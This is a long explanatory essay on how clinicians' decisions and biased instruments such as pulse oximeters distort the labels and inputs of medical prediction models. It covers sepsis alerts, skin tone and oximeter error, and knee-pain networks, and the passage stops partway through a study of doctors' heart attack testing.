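After a cardiac arrest, many patients reach the hospital in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), the outcome under continued treatment was unknowable because doctors had limited treatment or another crisis, such as organ failure, had cut recovery short.

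A developer who records all these patients as "did not recover" trains a model largely to predict when doctors withdraw life support. Suppose 100 patients share a discouraging sign, and 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors believe the sign makes recovery very unlikely, so they withdraw life support from 80 of the patients, chosen without regard to their true chances. Four of the remaining 20 recover, and the records show a recovery rate of 4% instead of 20%. If doctors trust a model trained on these records and withdraw support from everyone with the sign, nobody will recover and the model will seem to have been right, which researchers call a self-fulfilling prophecy.

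Dropping the 80 patients would give the right answer in this example, since 4 of the other 20 recovered. In practice, doctors try to withdraw support from the patients with the worst chances. The patients who stay on treatment are then healthier than the rest, and a model trained only on them may be too optimistic about the others.

Shen and colleagues also had labels from experts. Three to five experts had reviewed each case with an unknowable outcome and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers evaluated models separately on their accuracy for known outcomes and their agreement with the experts on the other cases. Models with similar AUROCs on known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the other patients, which a conventional test would not have shown. Training a model to agree more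 closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on known outcomes.

The researchers don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth. The experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

### Sepsis models that repeat doctors' suspicions

Clinicians' judgment can also enter a model through its inputs. Epic, whose medical records software is common in American hospitals, makes a model intended to warn of sepsis early. The first version, released in 2018, included antibiotic orders among its inputs. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a warning based on that order may add nothing to what they know.

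In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this version on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the formal definition.

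| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of hospitalizations, so an alert before clinicians suspected sepsis was about as informative as picking a patient at random. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) notes that the data that help a model identify sepsis accurately may enter the records too late to help clinicians.

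The decline probably comes only partly from the model copying clinicians' suspicion, because predicting sepsis earlier, with less data, is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis definition to 0.51 for those made before clinicians suspected sepsis. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied partly on the orders.

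Results from other evaluations of the first version vary widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trains on local data, and its inputs still include medications and procedures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made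 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90, so the new version's predictions seem to reflect much more than doctors' suspicions. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version.

The new version's labels still depend on clinicians. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so unrecognized sepsis counted as no sepsis. The high AUROCs show that the model can predict which patients clinicians will treat, but they don't show whether it would find the patients clinicians miss. Its alerts may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later defined a case. The researchers think this effect was small,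 because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions.

Wong and colleagues also checked the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no sign that it was disproportionately worse for any group, but this audit used the same labels. The lower culture rate for Black patients in MIMIC-IV could mean that doctors order too few cultures for them. If so, the audit would count some Black patients' missed sepsis as correct negatives.

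Recorded sepsis rates can also change with the definition and the patients included. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues recorded sepsis in 2.8% of visits by Black patients and 4.5% of visits by White patients. Kamran and colleagues, who used different definitions and studied only inpatients, had found rates of 6.2% for Black patients and 4.7% for White patients at the same medical center.

### What each correction must assume

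Many statistical corrections for selective labels depend on two assumptions, which Ulichney and Coston state formally. In medical terms, they are

P(ill | record, tested) = P(ill | record, untested)

P(tested | record) > 0 for every kind of patient

The first assumption is that, among patients with the same record, those whom doctors test are as likely to be ill as those they don't. It fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks gray and nobody writes that down. Researchers can't check this assumption from the data, because they don't have the outcomes of untested patients. The second assumption is that doctors test at least some patients of every kind, which researchers can partly check.

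In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, a standard correction failed when the first assumption didn't hold. The correction gave more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. When the weights were based on the ECG alone, AUROC among untested patients was 0.378, the same as with no correction. Adding the clinical signs that doctors used to decide whom to test raised it to 0.638. Training only on disease visible on the ECG also gave 0.638. That approach doesn't require knowing why doctors tested anyone, but it does need labels that separate visible from invisible disease, and it leaves the invisible cases out of the predicted risk.

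Chang and Wiens's correction also relies on the first assumption. It handles low testing rates better than weighting does, but it cannot learn anything about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers instead. If one doctor tests many more patients than another, the first doctor's results indicate what the second is missing. This works only if the two doctors see similar patients.

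The stage at which doctors discover a disease can also help reveal which groups they test too little. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) reason that if one group's kidney disease is usually more advanced at diagnosis, doctors have probably tested that group too little. In British records, people with diabetes had about 10 times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney damage in a six-month period as people without it. The researchers estimated how many people without diabetes would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested both groups equally often. Their estimate was 1.55 times the number that a standard model predicted, and 1.01 times the number predicted after their correction.

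Nobody can observe how many diagnoses equal testing would have produced, so that check depends on the method's assumptions: the disease never improves, it advances from early to late at the same rate in everyone, tests are always right, and doctors test late-stage patients equally often in every group. In simulations, where the researchers knew the truth, breaking some of these assumptions distorted the estimates, but the corrected model was still better calibrated than the standard one.

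A hospital could avoid most of these assumptions by testing a random sample of the patients doctors would not normally test. That is feasible for a blood culture but hard to justify for catheterization, and no hospital could ethically choose at random whose life support to withdraw.

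## Instruments that read differently on different patients

Testing every patient would still produce biased labels if the test gave different results for equally ill people. The best-known example is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It tends to read higher on patients with darker skin, so it is more likely to miss dangerously low oxygen in them.

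### How an oximeter turns light into a reading

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of hemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, that has oxygen attached. The reference standard is to measure it in arterial blood with a co-oximeter. Drawing that blood requires a needle or tube in an artery, so clinicians mostly use pulse oximeters.

Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann (2024), in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, explain the principle. The clip shines at least two wavelengths through the finger, typically red light at 660 nanometers and infrared at 940. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through flickers with the pulse. The device compares the two flickers, each as a fraction of the steady light at its wavelength:

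*R* = (red flicker ÷ steady red light) / (infrared flicker ÷ steady infrared light)

A higher *R* means less oxygen. Manufacturers find the curve that converts *R* into a saturation by experiment, and each device has its own. Typically, healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare *R* with the saturation of their arterial blood. A simplified curve is

saturation = 110 − 25*R*

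An *R* of 0.64 then gives a reading of 94%, and an error of 0.04 in *R* changes the reading by one percentage point.

Dividing by the steady light does not fully cancel the effect of skin pigment, even though pigment absorbs the same share of light throughout the heartbeat. One likely reason is that a red LED emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that reaches the blood is therefore a slightly different color in people with darker skin, so a curve that fits light-skinned volunteers will be slightly wrong for them. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, add that melanin weakens the red signal, so random noise distorts it more.

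### The evidence from American hospital records

Researchers had observed the problem since at least 1990, but it drew wide attention only in 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial samples in hospital records. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which most clinicians would find acceptable, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. Doctors use the term occult hypoxemia for dangerously low blood oxygen that an oximeter shows as acceptable.

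The records contained patients' race but not their skin tone, which varies a lot within any racial group. The two measurements could also be up to ten minutes apart, and a patient's oxygen level can change in that time.

### The English study of home oximeters

Martin, Doidge and colleagues avoided both weaknesses in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026). They tested five low-cost models that England's National Health Service had supplied to people with COVID-19 for home use. Between June 2022 and August 2024, they recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many people with darker skin. These patients already had a tube in an artery for routine blood samples. Just before each sample, staff put two of the oximeters on the same hand and recorded the readings. The 5,656 samples gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and arterial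 readings.

The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, a device that records the color of reflected light, on the back of each patient's hand. From the lightness (*L*) and yellowness (*b*) of the skin, they calculated

skin tone angle = arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*)

Lighter skin has a higher angle. The median angle was 46° among patients with light skin and −44° among those with dark skin, and the researchers used these two values for their main comparisons.

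At the same arterial saturation, all five oximeter models read higher on dark skin than light skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. The gap in missed cases of low saturation was much larger. The health service had told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. Martin and colleagues therefore estimated how often an oximeter would read above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. These misses were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common on dark skin.

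False alarms, however, were less common on dark skin. All five oximeter models tended to read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so the upward shift on dark skin made some readings of healthy saturations more accurate. Martin and colleagues say this undermines the simple view that oximeters work worse on darker skin. But misses are more serious than false alarms, because a miss can delay urgent treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unneeded oxygen or a wasted trip to hospital.

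The exact rates may not hold for people at home. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the effect of skin tone worse. Only 95 of the arterial samples had a saturation below 88%, too few for a precise estimate of occult hypoxemia. The study also didn't test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

Earlier bedside studies of oximeters had disagreed. One study of 394 intensive care patients found larger errors on darker skin, while another of 400 hospital patients found no effect. Both relied on subjective judgments of skin tone. A laboratory study that measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer found that nine of 11 fingertip oximeters performed worse on the darkest skin.

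### Why one percentage point matters

An error of about one point can matter because decisions often depend on a cutoff. Suppose readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and people seek help only if the reading is below 94%. The table shows what happens when skin pigment raises the average reading by one point.

| Invented example | Average reading | Errors | Average reading, one point higher | Errors |
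|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, near the cutoff | 93% | 31% missed | 94% | 50% missed |
| Low oxygen, well below the cutoff | 90% | 2% missed | 91% | 7% missed |
| Enough oxygen | 96% | 16% false alarms | 97% | 7% false alarms |

Near the cutoff, the shift raises the share of cases missed by 19 percentage points. Further below the cutoff, misses are rare, but the shift roughly triples them. It also more than halves the false alarms, as in the English study.

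The example also helps explain why the five models differed so much. When a model reads high on everyone, more patients with low oxygen have readings near or above the cutoff, and a further upward shift then causes many more misses.

### Why subtracting the average error is not enough

One possible remedy is to subtract a point or two from Black patients' readings. Patwari and colleagues tested this on 218,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings from 208 American hospitals, part of the data that Sjoding and colleagues had used. On average, oximeters read 2.60 points too high for Black patients and 1.58 points too high for White patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, with readings off by more than 10 points in 8.1% of their pairs, compared with 4.9% for White patients.

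Subtracting a constant from an oximeter's readings corrects their average error but doesn't reduce their scatter. Suppose readings average 90% in patients with low oxygen and 96% in patients with enough, and the cutoff is 93%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the oximeter misses 7% of the first group and gives false alarms for 7% of the second. With a standard deviation of 3 points, both error rates are 16%. Raising the cutoff to 94.5% brings the misses back to 7%, but false alarms rise to 31%.

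Patwari and colleagues found the same trade-off in real patients. They counted a true saturation below 88% as low, and they set cutoffs halfway between whole numbers because oximeters display no decimals.

| Patients | Cutoff | Low oxygen detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

A separate cutoff for Black patients nearly equalized the detection rate, but made false alarms 1.6 times as common as for White patients. No pair of cutoffs equalized both rates. For Asian patients, a correction of about one point nearly equalized both, although the researchers had only a twentieth as much data for them as for White patients.

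This is a good argument that a correction can't make the device equally accurate for everyone, but a correction could still be useful. The higher cutoff would catch about a third more of the Black patients with low oxygen, and a hospital might reasonably accept some extra false alarms in exchange.

Race is also a poor basis for the correction, apart from the controversy over race terms in kidney and lung formulas. People whom hospitals record as Black have a wide range of skin tones, so the same correction would be too large for some and too small for others. That range may also account for some of the scatter. Correcting for measured skin tone would be more precise, but the English results suggest that the right correction would also depend on the oximeter model and the saturation itself. Martin and colleagues concluded that their findings could not support a single rule for clinicians.

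### How regulators test oximeters

Manufacturers can meet the current international standard without showing that an oximeter works equally well on all skin tones. The standard requires measurements on only 10 people and does not specify their skin tones. It also uses a single measure of accuracy, the root mean square error, which combines average error and scatter.

Root mean square error squares each error, which removes its direction. If an oximeter with a scatter of 2 points read half a point too low on light skin and half a point too high on dark skin, its root mean square error would be 2.06 points for both groups, even though it read a full point higher on dark skin at the same oxygen level. In the English study, this measure showed no clear and consistent pattern by skin tone, despite the large differences in missed cases.

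Companies still advertise this number. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. A sensor with a scatter of 1.5 points and the same half-point errors in opposite directions would also score 1.6. The Philips sensor may not have such errors, but the figure can't rule them out.

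In 2013 the FDA recommended that oximeter manufacturers include at least two people with dark skin in their tests, or 15% of participants if that was more. Many apparently ignored the advice. Sleep Review describes a study by Kadija Ferryman and colleagues of 767 summaries of oximeters that the FDA had cleared for sale. Only 4.1% of the summaries from before the recommendation mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color, and the share rose to 25% for 2016 to 2024. These figures may understate how many manufacturers complied, since some might have tested people with dark skin without saying so in the summary. But a buyer still can't tell from a summary that omits this information whether the device works on dark skin.

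The FDA proposed stricter advice for testing oximeters in January 2025. Its draft recommends testing at least 150 people with diverse skin tones, taking 20 to 24 pairs of readings from each, and limits how much the average error may vary with skin tone. Undark (2025) reports that manufacturers could also submit data on oximeters already on the market, and that the FDA proposes to publish a list of the devices it has reviewed this way.

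Martin and colleagues think the limits may be too loose. In the range of saturations they studied, the draft would allow a difference of 1.5 points between very light and very dark skin, about the largest they found in any of the five models. In the invented example, raising the average reading by that much, from 93% to 94.5%, would increase the share of cases missed from 31% to 60%. An oximeter could therefore meet the draft's limits and still miss nearly twice as many cases on dark skin.

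The draft guidance is not yet final. The FDA's web page for it, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), marks it "Not for implementation". Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA's list of medical device news, *CDRH New* (2026), shows no final version through November 25. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, who could take another approach if it met the legal requirements.

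### Do faulty readings change treatment?

A wrong reading harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. Besides the reading, doctors look at how hard a patient is breathing, and in intensive care they can check arterial blood. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much racial differences in oxygen measurements affected the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the airway.

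They used two collections of American intensive care records, eICU with 37,222 admissions and MIMIC-IV with 4,897. For an outcome *Y*, such as whether a patient went on a ventilator, they estimated

effect = E[*Y* if Black] − E[*Y* if Black, but with oxygen data as if White]

The second term represents a hypothetical case in which a Black patient's oxygen data came from a White patient with the same background and the same other measurements, such as laboratory results and temperature. This is meant to separate the effect of the oxygen data from the many other ways race might affect care.

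| Effect of the difference in oxygen data on Black patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going on a ventilator | 0.21 percentage points lower | 0.46 percentage points lower |
| Time on the ventilator | 2.3 hours longer | 7.4 hours longer |

The effect on the number of patients ventilated is tiny, at about two to five fewer per 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors deciding whether to ventilate may use enough other information to avoid being misled. The effect on duration is larger, but the researchers don't know what causes it and call for more investigation.

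These estimates depend on an assumed causal diagram and would be wrong if an unrecorded factor influenced both the oxygen data and the other measurements. The oxygen data also included arterial saturation, so part of the effect could come from real differences in patients' oxygen levels rather than from the oximeter.

The choice of patients also limits the result. Every patient in the analysis had at least one arterial sample, so doctors had a chance to notice when the oximeter was wrong. Someone at home deciding whether to go to hospital has no such check and may have only the reading to rely on.

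### Oximeter readings as a model's input

A model that uses oximeter readings can estimate a patient's risk wrongly even if all its training labels are correct. Suppose a model has learned, mainly from patients with light skin, that the risk of needing intensive care rises by 4 percentage points for each point that the oximeter reading falls. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points higher on a patient with dark skin than on a light-skinned patient with the same blood oxygen, the model underestimates the darker-skinned patient's risk by 6 percentage points. A patient whose true risk is 24% gets a prediction of 18%, and an alarm set at 20% does not go off.

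A model could learn to adjust for this if it had enough patients with dark skin in its training data and some way to recognize them. The readings themselves partly provide a way to do so. Velichkovska and colleagues, who showed that models can predict race from vital signs, matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of similar age, diagnosis and severity of illness. Typical oximeter readings were 99% for the Black patients and 98% for the White patients, while arterial saturation was almost identical at 97.6% and 97.4%.

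The researchers then trained models to tell the two groups apart using heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with arterial readings. Heart and breathing rates were the same in both comparisons, so the oximeter seems to have added information about race that was mostly absent from the arterial readings. How often staff had measured each patient's vital signs was a weak predictor of group, with an AUROC of 0.57.

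As with X-rays, a model may still be able to use race when it is left out of the inputs. Whether this does harm depends largely on the labels. If the label is reliable, the model can learn that a reading of 94% is more worrying in some patients than in others. But if the label records whom doctors treated, and doctors trusted falsely reassuring readings, the model can learn to rate those same patients as low risk.

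Velichkovska and colleagues did not test whether the oximeter's error made any clinical prediction worse. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with oximeter readings and once with arterial readings, and compare the errors for each skin tone. The predicted outcome would have to be measured without either instrument. Even then, doctors take arterial samples mainly from patients they consider sick enough to need one, so the test could miss patients who received no further care because their oximeter reading was reassuring.

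### Oximeter readings as a label

Developers of new oxygen sensors often need far more data than arterial samples can provide, so they may use oximeter readings as the reference values. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that estimates oxygen saturation without touching the patient. A radio device in the bedroom detects breathing movements, and a neural network estimates saturation from the breathing pattern. The researchers trained and tested the network on about 48,000 hours of sleep recordings from 5,765 people who had worn a breathing belt and a pulse oximeter. They also tested it on radio recordings of 32 people.

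The network's labels come from oximeters, whose readings depend on skin color, even though radio waves and breathing patterns don't. Its average error against the oximeters was 1.58 points on the sleep recordings and 1.32 points on the radio recordings. If an oximeter reads one point too high on a person with dark skin, a network that returned the true saturation would be scored as one point off, and training would push it toward the wrong answer.

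Black participants had higher oximeter readings than White participants, but the network's predictions for the two groups differed less. From this, He and colleagues conclude that the network corrects or reduces the oximeter's bias.

Another possibility is that the network can't tell the groups apart from their breathing. Both groups would then share the label errors, as in the earlier invented example, and the gap between their predictions would disappear while the errors remained. The network's predictions also had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the oximeter readings, and a model that predicts values close to the average will shrink any difference between groups, including a real one. He and colleagues did not compare the predictions with arterial blood, which could have shown whether they were more accurate than the oximeter for Black participants.

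The result could also change with the inputs. He and colleagues gave the network each person's sex, and they mention race as another input that developers could easily add. A network given race could learn to reproduce the oximeter's gap in full, because this would bring its predictions closer to the labels.

### Forehead thermometers

Forehead thermometers, which estimate body temperature from the infrared radiation that the skin gives off, raise a similar concern. In 2022, Sivasubramanium Bhavani and colleagues compared forehead and oral temperatures in hospital patients and found that forehead thermometers detected fewer fevers than oral thermometers in Black patients but not in White patients. Oral thermometers are an imperfect standard, and the study compared patients by race, so it can't show that skin pigment is the cause.

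A missed fever could affect both a model's inputs and its labels. If a model that warns of sepsis uses the falsely low temperature as an input, the patient would look healthier to it. The low reading may also persuade a doctor not to order a blood culture. Under definitions of sepsis that require a culture, the hospital would then record that the patient did not have sepsis. A model trained on those records would learn from a wrong input and a wrong label that both came from the same thermometer.

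## Training on outcomes instead of doctors' judgments

Most of the flawed labels described so far came from clinicians' decisions and faulty instruments, and models trained on them can repeat the errors. Two studies provide the best evidence that a model can instead improve on the judgment it learns from or replaces. One trained a model on patients' own reports of pain, and the other checked doctors' testing decisions against what later happened to their patients.

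### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Knee osteoarthritis, a gradual breakdown of the joint, affects about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists usually rate its severity from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the grade decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report much more pain than White patients with the same grade.

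Earlier research had suggested that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress or social isolation. But that conclusion depends on the grade being accurate. If the grade misses painful damage, especially in Black patients, doctors may overlook a problem that physical therapy or surgery could treat.

Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this in 2021 using data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a national study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They had X-rays from 4,172 patients, who had also rated the pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it. The ratings gave a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain.

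Pierson's team trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone. Training minimized

(pain − predicted pain)² + *λ* × Σ (feature − predicted feature)²

The second term covers 19 features that radiologists graded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and *λ* sets its weight. The network therefore still learned partly from radiologists' grades, but the team chose the network's settings by how well it predicted pain.

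They then tested it on 1,295 patients they had kept out of training. For each group, they measured the gap in average pain that remained between patients with the same severity, as measured by either the radiologists' grade or the network's score.

| Gap in average pain score | No adjustment | Same radiologists' grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
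| Income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| No college degree and others | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap, and the network's score accounted for 43% (confidence interval 33% to 56%). Radiologists' MRI readings, available for about a fifth of the observations, did no better than the X-ray grade. They accounted for 2% of the gap in those patients, compared with 52% for the network's score.

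The team also retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that included them. The network trained without Black patients accounted for about 21% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. The others averaged about 45%, or 4.9 times as much as the grade. Changing the label therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, and including them roughly doubled the share of the gap explained.

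The network is still a poor predictor of any one person's pain. Its score explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Such a score can still explain much of the gap between groups, because many individual differences cancel out in a group's average. Doctors can better learn how much a knee hurts by asking the patient, so the score would be more useful as evidence that the pain has a cause in the knee.

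### A simulated change in who could get surgery

That evidence could affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get one. In Pierson's data, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of having knee surgery and more than twice the odds of taking opioids.

Pierson's team simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for surgery if the patient has severe pain and the grade is at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, setting the cutoff so that the same number of knees counted as severely damaged. Among Black patients' knees, the share eligible for surgery rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were severely painful but ineligible fell from 51% to 40%.

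Some of this increase is probably automatic, because the rule requires severe pain and a score trained to predict pain will coincide with severe pain more often than the grade does. Eligibility also rose for patients with low incomes (from 10% to 13%) and those without a degree (from 9% to 14%).

The researchers call this analysis speculative. They didn't observe how surgeons made their decisions, and formal guidelines require only that an X-ray show some damage. Nobody has shown that the newly eligible patients would benefit from an operation.

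### Shortcut learning and the beer-drinking knees

A network can predict pain from an X-ray without detecting anything that causes pain. This can happen through shortcut learning, in which a model predicts from an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives the example of models that identified collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them. Such a model would be least useful for untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

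Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens with knee X-rays. They used images from the same national study and the same basic type of network as Pierson's team to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although neither habit should be visible in a knee.

The networks had picked up on other things that varied with diet. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a page from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identify the clinic. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers blocked one clue, the network learned to use another, and preprocessing the images could not solve the problem.

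A model can predict better than chance from a single clue. Suppose 70% of patients at one clinic avoid beer, compared with 30% at another clinic of the same size. A model that could identify only a patient's clinic would reach an AUROC of 0.70 without any information about what individual patients drink.

Hill, a machine learning scientist, says that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns in medicine. Pierson's study reports such a pattern, so its checks matter a great deal.

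### Could the pain score be a shortcut too?

Pierson's team covered up small parts of each X-ray to see which ones changed the prediction most. In the example they published, these were in and around the joint, as hoped, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the right features. The bean model also produced heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes as spurious. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical images, warns that a model may use the wrong feature within the correct region.

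The statistical checks are more convincing. The score still predicted pain among patients with the same age, sex, body mass index, clinic and several other characteristics. A one-point difference in the score corresponded to a 0.77-point difference in pain, compared with 0.94 without these adjustments. The team also trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the score then accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. A network that relied entirely on quirks of particular clinics would not have done so well at a new one. Still, 31% is noticeably less than 43%, and all five sites belonged to one research project.

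Race is the hardest shortcut to rule out. Networks can recognize race in several kinds of medical images, and Black patients in this study reported more pain. Suppose Black and White patients had equally damaged knees, but stress added 10 points of pain for Black patients. A network that recognized race could add those 10 points to its predictions for them. Adjusting for its score would make the racial gap disappear, even though knee damage didn't cause the extra pain.

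The team checked that the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education. It did, at 0.83 points of pain per point of score. This shows that the network learned more than race, but it doesn't show that race played no part in closing the gap. In the team's regression,

remaining gap = total gap − *k* × (difference in average score between the groups)

where *k* is the amount of pain that goes with one point of score within a group. The check confirms that *k* is well above zero. The difference in average scores could still come partly from recognizing race.

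The network trained without Black patients is better evidence on this point. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it accounted for about 21% of the gap. It could still have used something linked to both race and pain, such as body weight, although in the main analysis the score predicted pain better than the grade did within every weight category. The further improvement from adding Black patients is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned either to recognize kinds of damage more common in Black patients or to associate race with pain.

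Knee X-rays very likely contain signs of pain that the standard grade misses, but how much of the racial gap these signs explain is less certain. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that "the pain is in the knee". That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because more than half the gap remained after adjustment and nobody knows which features the network used. The philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022) also point out, in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, that the team gave no causal explanation for pain inside the knee.

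A stricter test would compare the two knees of one patient. Race, income, clinic and equipment are the same for both, so a network that correctly identified the more painful knee would have to be using something else. The test still would not show how much of the pain gap between groups comes from the knee.

### Research on knees since 2021

Pierson's team asked for validation in independent populations, but neither such a test nor a clinical trial of their model seems to have appeared. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of models that predict how the disease will develop. All but one used the Osteoarthritis Initiative for training, as Pierson's team did, and only 27% tested a model on outside data. The median AUROC was 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external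 ones.

*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of the mismatch between pain and X-rays. The researchers sorted 20,030 patients at Emory, a large US health system, into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, pain averaged about 8 out of 10 despite only moderate damage on X-rays. That group was 54% Black, compared with 29% in the group with the most damage. Patients in the high-pain group also tended to get knee replacements later or not at all, even after the researchers adjusted for pain and X-ray grade.

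This confirms that the patients Pierson's team worried about exist outside the original study. It doesn't show whether their pain comes from the knee, because the researchers had no better measure of damage than the standard grade.

### Checking doctors' heart attack tests against later events

The knee study changed the label a model learned from. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used outcomes mainly to decide whether a model or a doctor was right when they disagreed. It studied which emergency patients doctors tested for a blocked heart artery, either with catheterization or with a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder.

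Their data covered 246,265 visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to one of these treatments. The model used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. They then applied it to patients they had kept out of training.

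Finding unnecessary tests was relatively simple, because the tested patients' results were known. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 1% got a stent or bypass, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers converted these rates into the cost of gaining one year of life. The average was $89,714, below $150,000, a common limit for what is worth paying. The cost was $46,017 in the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk and $1,352,466 in the lowest fifth, and around 62% of tests exceeded the $150,000 limit.

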